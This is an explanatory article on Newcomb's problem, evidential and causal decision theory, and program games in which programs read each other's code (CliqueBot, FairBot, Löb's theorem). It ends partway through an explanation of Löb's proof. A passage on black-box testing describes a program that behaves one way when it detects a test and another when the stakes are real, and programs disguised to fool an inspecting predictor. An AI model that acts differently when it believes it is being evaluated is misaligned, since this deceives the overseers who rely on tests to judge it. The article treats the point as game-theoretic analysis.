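# Beliefs about other agents' programs as an approach to Newcomb-like problems

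## Newcomb's problem and games between programs that read each other

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision whose payoff depends on another party's prediction of that decision, or on some other correlation between the decision and what the other party does. Philosophers have argued over such problems since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the case that gave them their name. In the 1980s, game theorists separately studied a similar problem, in which players have computer programs choose their moves and each program can read the other's code before it acts. One approach combines these two lines of work by treating the other party as a program whose code is unknown. The agent assigns probabilities to the programs the other party might be running, works out how each would respond to the agent's own program, and chooses on that basis.

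### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Nozick added that the box also stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to leave the choice to a random event. The agent knows all of this.

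| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box rests on expected value. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. More generally, if the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and both are worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, so taking one box is better on average whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, provided that the agent values each dollar equally. Leslie (1991) describes a more reliable predictor. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at random at the last moment, and the predictor has been right every time.

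The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. The million is either already in the opaque box or not, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is not, the payoffs are $1,000 and nothing. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in either case, so decision theorists say that it dominates taking only the opaque box.

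People disagree about Newcomb's problem, and they tend to be sure of their answers. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick, who had gone through the readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. The other 22 proposed ways of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

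Many one-boxers had a reasonable objection to the dominance argument. They held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the state of the world is probabilistically independent of the act, and that in Newcomb's problem it is not, because the million is far more likely to be there if the agent takes one box. Nozick had considered this reply in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the man's career has no effect on who his father is.

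Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state, and he favoured taking both boxes. He also conceded that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, and the resemblance here is imperfect. A man who already knows that he would prefer the academic life has most of the bad news before he chooses, so the choice may tell him little more, whereas Newcomb's predictor has forecast the choice itself.

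### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists turned the two arguments into two general theories of choice. Both score an act *A* by the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, but they use different probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state *S* conditional on the act:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) · u(*A*, *S*)

An EDT agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is high given one-boxing and low given two-boxing, so the agent takes only that box.

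Causal decision theory (CDT) uses probabilities that do not shift with the act unless the act has a causal influence. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave,

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · u(*A*, *K*)

where each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One box then scores 1,000,000*q* and both boxes score 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so no value of *q* can make one box the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers several other formulations, among them the one with which Allan Gibbard and William Harper separated the two theories in 1978; all of them lead to two-boxing here.

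The most common objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up rich. Its defenders answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who leaves with a million dollars would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They give the same answer even if the predictor is infallible. Some of them concede that it may be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, since a predictor who detects it will fill the box, even though acting on the disposition when the moment comes is irrational. A causal decision theorist can therefore favour one-boxing as a standing rule while rejecting it as an act. This distinction matters here because someone who writes a program for others to inspect is choosing a rule.

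### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

The predictor can be a fallible human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

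| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, but both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

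Suppose the other player is a psychological twin, who thinks just as the first player does, and both players know this. Let *a* be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the first player does, and *b* the probability that the twin cooperates given that the first player defects. Under the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 3*a* − 1 and defecting is worth 3*b*, so the player should cooperate whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 1/3. For a perfect twin, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 0. Under the causal calculation, the twin cooperates with some probability *q* that the player cannot affect. Cooperating is worth 3*q* − 1 and defecting is worth 3*q*, so the player should defect, however similar the two players are.

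Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoners' dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, made the stronger claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. The only apparent difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice rather than on a prediction.

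Lewis removed that difference in stages. First, the prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Second, nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's situation and seeing what the replica does. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

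The payoffs in the table above match Lewis's construction if the large prize is worth 3, the small one is worth 1, and 1 is subtracted from every outcome. Lewis also worked out how reliable a replica has to be before the two theories disagree. If *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the replica's reliability, averaged over the agent's two possible choices, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold is 0.5005 with Newcomb's sums and 2/3 with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Exceeding 2/3 is equivalent to the condition that *a* − *b* exceed 1/3.

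Not everyone accepts that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Hurley and Bermúdez for arguments that the two differ in significant ways. Lewis's point about imperfect replicas matters most for dealings with real opponents. He thought one should defect against any replica, but if he is right that the puzzles share a structure, even a fairly poor replica is enough to raise the question of whether to cooperate.

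### Superrationality and the copy assumption

A more ambitious version of the argument for cooperating with a twin does not require the players to be twins. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a statement of it by J. V. Howard. If both players are rational and each knows that the other is, each can regard the other as someone very similar to himself in the same situation. Whatever one finally decides, the other will decide too, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality".

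The argument for cooperation depends on the copy assumption, which says that the other agent will decide as one does because it reasons in the same way. A causal decision theorist can accept this assumption and still think that defection is the right answer to the prisoner's dilemma. On that view, two rational players will both defect, just as two good students doing the same sum will both get the right answer. The copy assumption favours cooperation only if one also reads the choice evidentially, treating one's own decision as evidence of what the other agent will do.

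Its more practical weakness appears when the agents are similar but not identical. The assumption gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 for an exact copy, but it gives no values for someone who is merely quite similar to oneself, and the answer then depends on whether *a* − *b* is above or below 1/3. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on both literatures, observes that it is hard to tell how similar even a brother with the same upbringing is. Exact copies of a computer program, however, are common.

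More information about general resemblance would not necessarily help. Two players might share every step of the superrational argument except the last, where one of them reflects that the other is now sure to cooperate, and defects. They reason almost identically but make opposite choices. Two players might also both decide by tossing a coin. Their methods are the same, yet one player's choice carries no information about the other's, so *a* equals *b* and both theories favour defection. Lewis rightly specified a replica that matches the agent "in the respects relevant to my decision", but the agent still has to find out which respects those are and whether the other person shares them.

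In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note that the literature on Newcomb's problem had discussed cooperation with inexact copies only informally. They formalize it by giving each player's policy a possibly noisy measure of how different the two policies are. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium in which both players submit policies that cooperate below some level of difference and defect above it. A player who tries to defect more often increases the difference, so the other player's policy defects more too. This works because the policies receive a credible measure of the right kind of similarity, which an agent facing a stranger usually doesn't have.

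The economist Ken Binmore objected to the copy assumption. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who may not reason as he does. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. Binmore thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. But he also suggested making hypotheses about an opponent's reasoning precise by modelling the players as Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and letting them exchange descriptions of themselves before they play.

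### Program games and CliqueBot

The suggestion leads to the program game. Take any two-player game as the base game, with action sets A₁ and A₂ and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. The players do not choose actions directly. Player 1 submits a program *p*₁ and player 2 submits a program *p*₂. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs an action, so that *p*₁(*p*₂) is the action that player 1's program takes on reading player 2's. The payoff to player *i* is the base-game payoff from those actions:

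Uᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = uᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁))

A program that runs forever leaves the payoff undefined, so the simplest treatments allow only programs that are guaranteed to halt. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. A pair (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a program equilibrium if U₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) ≥ U₁(*p*, *p*₂) for every program *p* that player 1 could submit, and the corresponding condition holds for player 2.

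What the change of setting does for the dispute between CDT and EDT is easy to miss. In the ordinary dilemma a player's act has no causal effect on the other player's act. In the program game a player's choice of program does have one, because the other program reads it. A causal decision theorist who knows which program the opponent has submitted can therefore have an ordinary causal reason to submit a program that cooperates. Oesterheld and colleagues make the general point that the people who design the programs are in a normal strategic situation, even where the programs themselves would face a Newcomb-like one. (If the two designers are themselves twins, of course, each one's choice of program is evidence about the other's, and Newcomb's problem reappears one level up.)

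The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can refer to its own code by a standard trick called quining, in which the code contains what it needs to reconstruct itself. The table below shows payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma for CliqueBot, DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Each entry is the payoff to the player who submits the program at the left.

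| | against CliqueBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each copy compares the two programs' texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 2. This is an equilibrium. If player 1 switches to any other program, player 2's CliqueBot detects the mismatch and defects, so player 1 gets −1 if the new program cooperates and 0 if it defects. Both are less than 2, and the same reasoning applies to player 2, so neither can gain by deviating alone. A player who submits CliqueBot also can't be exploited, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which will cooperate too. A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, since no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot.

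At least four authors arrived at this program: Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, who gave program equilibrium its name. The idea is close to superrationality but less vague, because CliqueBot checks whether its opponent is a copy instead of assuming that it is.

However, CliqueBot cooperates only if the two programs' texts match exactly. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, but player 2 types an extra space that has no effect on how the code runs. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects. Both players get 0 instead of 2, although their programs implement the same idea and each would have cooperated with its own copy. Oesterheld gives Filan a similar example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect,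 otherwise cooperate".

The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 0 to 2 by adopting the other's exact text. If both do so at once, however, they swap texts and still don't match. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact code, but those who write their programs independently cannot count on matching. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. CliqueBot could be given a list of acceptable programs instead of a single text, but someone would still have to solve the original problem of deciding beforehand which programs to accept. Later authors replaced the comparison of texts with programs that simulate the opponent or look for a proof about its behaviour.

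### Belief over programs

In a program game, each program can read the other's code, but in most Newcomb-like problems the agent has no such access. The predictor may know a great deal about the agent, while the agent knows the predictor only by reputation, and two prisoners in separate cells have at best a rough idea of each other's minds. The agent can instead hold a belief over programs, which is a probability distribution over the code the other agent may be running. This allows for many hypotheses about the other agent, whereas the copy assumption allows for only one.

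Suppose a player gives probability 0.5 to an opponent who runs CliqueBot in its usual text, 0.2 to one who runs it with the extra space, and 0.3 to one who runs DefectBot. Submitting the usual text has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, since the program and the other two possible opponents would defect against each other and get 0. Submitting the version with the space gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and submitting DefectBot gives 0. The player can now treat the extra space as one more possibility to weigh, instead of a disaster, and does not have to judge how similar the two players are.

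Unlike the copy assumption, the procedure also holds the other agent's code fixed. An agent who relies on the copy assumption and considers defecting must imagine the other agent with a different decision procedure, one that also defects. An agent with a belief over programs asks only how the other's existing code would respond to each of her options. CliqueBot's code, for example, stays the same whether or not hers matches it. All the dependence between the two agents must then come from what the other program reads or predicts about hers and from her initial probabilities, which were made up in the example above.

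## Writing a Newcomb-like problem as a choice of program

Applying a belief over programs to Newcomb's problem means describing the predictor as a program. The player first submits a program. The predictor's program takes that program as input and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The player's program then chooses one box or both.

As Nozick stipulated, the prediction still comes before anyone takes a box, and the contents of the opaque box can't change once the predictor has set it up. But the player now chooses her program before the predictor decides, so she can't reason that the million is already there or already missing. As in other program games, her choice of program causally affects what the other program does, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes does not apply to that choice.

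If the player knew that the predictor read programs perfectly, her decision would be easy, since a one-boxing program would earn $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program $1,000. But she will rarely know this, and may doubt that the predictor reads anything at all, so she has to assign probabilities to the different ways the predictor might work.

### How likely the predictor must be to read the program

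Suppose the player considers three programs that the predictor might be running. She gives weight *s* to one that reads her program and is right about it with probability *a*, weight *f* to one that always fills the opaque box, and the remaining weight to one that never does. The last two columns show the probability that the opaque box is full.

| Predictor's program | Weight | She submits a one-boxing program | She submits a two-boxing program |
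|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her program | *s* | *a* | 1 − *a* |
| Always fills the box | *f* | 1 | 1 |
| Never fills the box | 1 − *s* − *f* | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the rows gives the expected value of each program in dollars:

V(one-boxing) = 1,000,000(*sa* + *f*)

V(two-boxing) = 1,000,000(*s*(1 − *a*) + *f*) + 1,000

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes *f*:

V(one-boxing) − V(two-boxing) = 1,000,000 · *s*(2*a* − 1) − 1,000

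The one-boxing program is therefore better exactly when *s*(2*a* − 1) exceeds 0.001.

This condition is easy to meet. Suppose a player thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the predictor reads her program, and that a predictor who reads it is right only six times in ten. With *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.6, the one-boxing program has an advantage of 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 − 1,000 = $19,000. It keeps an advantage at this accuracy for any *s* above 0.005, or above 0.001 if a predictor who reads the program is always right.

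The weight *f* greatly affects how much the player can expect to win, but not which program she should submit, because a predictor that ignores its input adds the same amount to both programs' expected winnings. With the same *s* and *a*, the two programs are worth $60,000 and $41,000 when *f* is 0, and $960,000 and $941,000 when *f* is 0.9.

CDT and EDT agree on these figures, because *s* and *f* are the same whichever program the player submits. If her choice of program were evidence about which predictor she faced, EDT would use different weights for the two programs and CDT would not, so the two theories could disagree again.

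When *s* is 1, the condition becomes *a* > 0.5005, which is the accuracy above which EDT recommends one box in the original problem. A causal decision theorist choosing a program then has the same threshold as an evidential decision theorist choosing an act. For other sums of money, the number to exceed is the small prize divided by the large one. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of a million, that number would be 0.1, and the player with *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.6 would do better by $800 to submit the two-boxing program.

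The table can also include predictors that count against one-boxing. A contrary predictor, for instance, reads programs perfectly but fills the box only for two-boxers. If the player moves weight *t* to it from the predictors that ignore her program, the condition for one-boxing becomes *s*(2*a* − 1) − *t* > 0.001. In the example, a weight of 0.019 on the contrary predictor would cancel one-boxing's $19,000 advantage. The low threshold is therefore not enough to justify one-boxing for a player who knows almost nothing about the predictor. She also needs some reason to think that a predictor who reads her program is more likely to reward one-boxing than to punish it.

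### The prediction must depend on the program

The calculation works only if the predictor's output depends on the program the player submits, and only if the player is choosing that program rather than some later act.

Choosing through a program matters only when the other program can read it. Otherwise, as Oesterheld points out to Filan, a player could submit a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates, but this would hardly differ from cooperating directly. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to manage its donations. Others can make their own behaviour depend on the system's source code if the charity publishes it, but not if the charity deploys the system without telling anyone how it works.

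A predictor's record does not show whether this condition holds. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could stage a Newcomb problem today if the predictor only had to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. His predictor could examine a participant and use statistical patterns that link people's choices to facts such as their age, grades and place of birth.

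A predictor that uses only a player's background, such as where she was born, makes the same prediction whatever program she submits. It therefore belongs in the rows of the table that ignore her program, and its accuracy adds nothing to *s*. Her choice may still be evidence about how the predictor has classified her. She cannot dismiss this evidence by considering her birthplace, because Neal requires that, given her choice, nothing she knows about herself should change her confidence in the prediction. EDT then recommends taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both. Neal thinks that taking both is right in such realistic cases, and the program formulation gives him no reason to change his mind.

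A predictor can have an impressive record without examining anybody. If 99 out of 100 participants take one box, a predictor that always fills the box will be right 99 per cent of the time. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the observation that high overall accuracy need not mean high accuracy for each of the two choices. To estimate *s* from the record, a player would have to check how often the predictor was right about two-boxers, and whether it had looked at their programs or only at their grades.

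The problem becomes more complicated when the predictor reads only part of the program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies program games in which a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full code. A transparency map determines this belief from the program the opponent actually submitted. If the map gives the same belief for every program, nobody learns anything, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. If the map always identifies the opponent's exact program, the result is the ordinary program game.

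Between these extremes, revealing some information may still change nothing. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and any belief it might receive, she could replace it with another that looks the same to her opponent and takes any action she likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, because a player whose opponent was going to cooperate could always switch to a lookalike that defects, and the opponent would still cooperate. Full transparency prevents such a switch because no two different programs look the same.

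Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing. If the opponent sees only a program's behaviour on a set of test inputs, the player can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. In Newcomb's problem, such a program would take one box whenever it detects a test and both boxes when the money is real. Against a predictor that never detects the difference, it earns $1,000 more than a program that always takes one box, and the dominance argument for taking both boxes applies again.

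The threshold above compares two undisguised programs. Suppose instead that a two-boxing program is disguised as a one-boxer, and that a predictor who reads it sees through the disguise with probability *d*, treating it as an ordinary two-boxer if so and as a one-boxer otherwise. The undisguised one-boxing program beats the disguised program when *s* · *d*(2*a* − 1) exceeds 0.001. With *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.6, the predictor must see through the disguise more than 5 per cent of the time. So the prediction has to depend on what the program will do, not only on features of its text that the player can freely copy.

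### The choice must come before the reading

The other condition is that participants deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes. In Neal's version of the problem, they pass through an examination room before the boxes are filled and enter a deliberation room afterwards, where they have ample time, pencil and paper. Neal considers this order crucial because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then give the same advice.

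The program formulation moves the decision to before the examination. A programmer who publishes her code and then lets it run has already decided by that point. It is less clear whether a person can commit herself that early. She can resolve to take one box, and the predictor may detect the resolution, but she can still reconsider once she reaches the deliberation room. A program of the simple kind discussed here cannot reconsider unless its code already provides for it.

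Some philosophers deny that the deliberation room makes much difference. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn holds that the participant's decision exists before the prediction, even if she has not yet thought about the question, because thinking only reveals her latent view. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue for one-boxing on the related ground that a rational person's mental states are coherent over time. They compare this constraint to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. Neal replies that these positions seem to contradict the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

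Even if Spohn is right, his view supports only part of what the calculation requires. If deliberation is the running of a program that was already in place, then a predictor may well have read that program, and the prediction may depend on it. But it doesn't follow that the participant ever chose the program. She may only find out in the deliberation room which one she has been running. Decision theorists disagree about the separate question of what she should do at that point.

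### The world as a program

An early version of this approach treated the whole world as a program. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) asked readers of the LessWrong forum to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Wei Dai was asking what S should be, and therefore rejected the obvious answer that the algorithm should choose Y by running S.

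Wei Dai first considered what happens if S returns one output instead of another. Any program that calls S on input X will receive that output and continue accordingly, and the choice also affects programs that instead call something logically equivalent to S. He then treated the physical universe as a program P that runs S as a subroutine. An agent that knew P could find every place where P calls S with input X, work out what would follow from each possible output, and return the output that leads to the best result.

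An agent that does not know which program the universe is running can put a probability distribution over the candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Let E stand for a list of execution histories, one for each candidate. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over such lists, and it returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where U(E) is the utility of the histories in the list.

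Wei Dai uses a problem called counterfactual mugging as an example. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Wei Dai's code, the prediction is the output of a function that takes S as one of its inputs, just as the predictor in the table above takes the player's program. The agent starts with $100, so if the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays has an expected balance of $5,050 and an agent that refuses has $100. Paying is better whenever it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than 0.01, which is again the small sum divided by the large one.

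Wei Dai's distribution differs from a belief over an opponent's code in that it covers entire worlds, of which the predictor is only one part. He also introduced it as a way to represent what the agent cares about, suitable when its preferences about one possible world don't depend on what happens in another. He left a large gap in the procedure, because the agent may be unable to complete the mathematical reasoning needed to work out what follows from an output. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities, and described how to handle such uncertainty as an open problem.

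In the LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, cousin_it (2010) wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program. The world's function calls the agent's function once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to decide how much to pay out. The agent can read the source code of both functions. It looks for proofs that returning a certain action implies a certain payoff, then returns the action with the highest payoff it has found. It easily proves that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and that two-boxing implies $1,000, so it takes one box. The agent needs no probability distribution because the world is completely known. cousin_it also warned that the method explains only how an agent can reason about its own possible choices, and that an agent who reasoned about another agent in this way would "fail miserably".

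Several people contributed to the program formulation. Game theorists had studied games in which programs read each other's code since the 1980s. In a note on credit, cousin_it claimed only the post's particular formalization and said it built on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's. Nesov's idea built on the theory in Wei Dai's post, which readers later called updateless decision theory, and which built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The threshold in this section needs only part of this work, because it uses ordinary expected value once the player has probabilities for the predictor's program.

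### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, try to dissolve the paradox differently, by denying that one-boxers and two-boxers are discussing the same problem. Benford, a physicist, had published papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take just one box, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

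Wolpert and Benford give the two classic arguments to characters called Fearful, who takes one box, and Realist, who takes both. Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the prediction. The joint probability of the two can be split up in two ways:

Fearful: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) · P(*g* | *y*)

Realist: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g*) · P(*y* | *g*)

In Fearful's game, the player sets the probability of each choice, P(*y*), and the predictor sets its accuracy, P(*g* | *y*). If the predictor is perfect, the player does best by taking one box for certain. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(*g*) and the player sets P(*y* | *g*), which must be the same for every *g* because she does not know the prediction. Whatever P(*g*) is, she does best by taking both boxes. Each character maximises expected utility in his own game, so Wolpert and Benford conclude that the principles of expected utility and dominance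 never conflict.

The two games are incompatible. Suppose the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the prediction, as Realist believes she can, and the predictor forecasts one box with probability *q*. The predictor will be right about a fraction *q* of one-box choices and a fraction 1 − *q* of two-box choices. These fractions add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed one half. Wolpert and Benford prove more generally that if the predictor has the same accuracy above one half for both choices, the player's choice can be independent of the prediction only if she is certain to make one particular choice.

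The clash arises at almost any level of accuracy, and they infer from this that the predictor's accuracy is a "red herring". But accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. If the predictor is right with probability 0.5004, even Fearful should take both boxes, because taking only one would be worth $200 less in expectation.

The more serious difficulty is that a two-boxer need not be playing Realist's game. Neal objects that if the prediction and the choice are independent, the predictor has no skill, and its skill is the defining feature of the problem. But a causal decision theorist can accept that the prediction and the choice are correlated, because she denies only that her choice causes the prediction.

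Wolpert and Benford consider the lack of a time variable an advantage of their analysis. They say nothing changes if the prediction comes after the choice, even if the predictor watches the player choose. Realist would then have to believe that he could completely hide his choice. But if the predictor watched a causal decision theorist choose and filled the box afterwards, her choice would determine its contents, so she would take one box rather than two. Their analysis cannot distinguish this case from the original problem, so it omits the feature on which her argument for taking both boxes depends.

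The program formulation brings that feature back by adding a third variable. Let *p* be the player's program. The predictor reads *p* to produce *g*, and running *p* produces *y*, so that

P(*p*, *g*, *y*) = P(*p*) · P(*g* | *p*) · P(*y* | *p*)

Because the prediction and the choice both depend on the program, they can now be correlated although neither causes the other. Fearful is right that they tend to match, but the act itself has no effect on the box, as Realist says. Wolpert and Benford note that, in conventional game theory, Fearful's reasoning would require the player to move before the predictor, which they reject as incompatible with Newcomb's order of events. Submitting a program lets the player move before the predictor without changing that order, because the prediction still precedes the act.

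Wolpert and Benford hold that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" because it doesn't specify which game a person facing the boxes is playing. In a footnote, they consider a player who may pick the game. If the predictor is perfect in Fearful's game, she should prefer Realist's game, and take both boxes, only if the probability that the predictor fills the box in Realist's game exceeds 0.999. But the problem doesn't specify that probability either.

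A player who submits a program can act even if she is unsure which kind of predictor she faces, because her uncertainty becomes the weight *s*. This doesn't conflate the two games, since each hypothesis in her table describes only one of them. However, the formulation doesn't specify how to set *s*, and it doesn't cover someone who arrives after the predictor has filled the boxes and never had a program to submit. It also takes *a* as given, but to be right about a program, a predictor needs some way of working out what the program will do, which is harder if the program is trying to predict the predictor at the same time.

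## Working out how another program will respond

A belief over programs is useful only if the player can tell how each candidate would respond to her own program. This is easy for DefectBot, which ignores its input, and for CliqueBot, which only compares two texts. It is harder when each program chooses its move by predicting the other's.

### Why running the other program is not enough

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but two programs that run each other may never halt. For example, a program called Copycat runs its opponent on Copycat's own code and returns the action that the opponent returned. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But if both players submit Copycat, player 1's program starts a run of player 2's, which starts a run of player 1's, and so on forever, so neither program returns an action.

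Asking which outcomes would be consistent doesn't settle what two Copycats will do, because they would be copying each other correctly if both cooperated and also if both defected. Barasz and colleagues raise this difficulty for an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for "fixed points", pairs of actions that fit each program's rule for responding to the other. Many interesting pairs of programs have several fixed points or none. For example, if Copycat meets a program that always does the opposite of its opponent, no pair of actions fits both rules.

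No procedure can always halt and correctly predict what every program will do on every input. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

This result rules out a method that works for all programs, but not one that works for many of them and takes a safe action when it fails. Two such methods are known. One searches for a proof of what the opponent will do, and the other runs the opponent but gives each run a chance of stopping early.

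### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements such as "program X cooperates on reading program Y" because programs can be coded as numbers and their computations as arithmetic. This first version of FairBot is idealised because it allows proofs of any length, and a search with no limit would never end if no proof existed.

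If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such programs unexploitable. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but unlike CliqueBot, FairBot doesn't require its opponent to have any particular text. An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference if PA can still prove that the opponent cooperates.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also cooperates with another FairBot, though this is less obvious. Each will cooperate only if there is a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it might seem that both proof searches must fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, says that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had tried to predict the outcome without a hint, and that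 all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove φ itself. This is surprising because we expect any statement with a proof to be true, so the condition looks harmless. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. So PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

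The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The proof has three steps.

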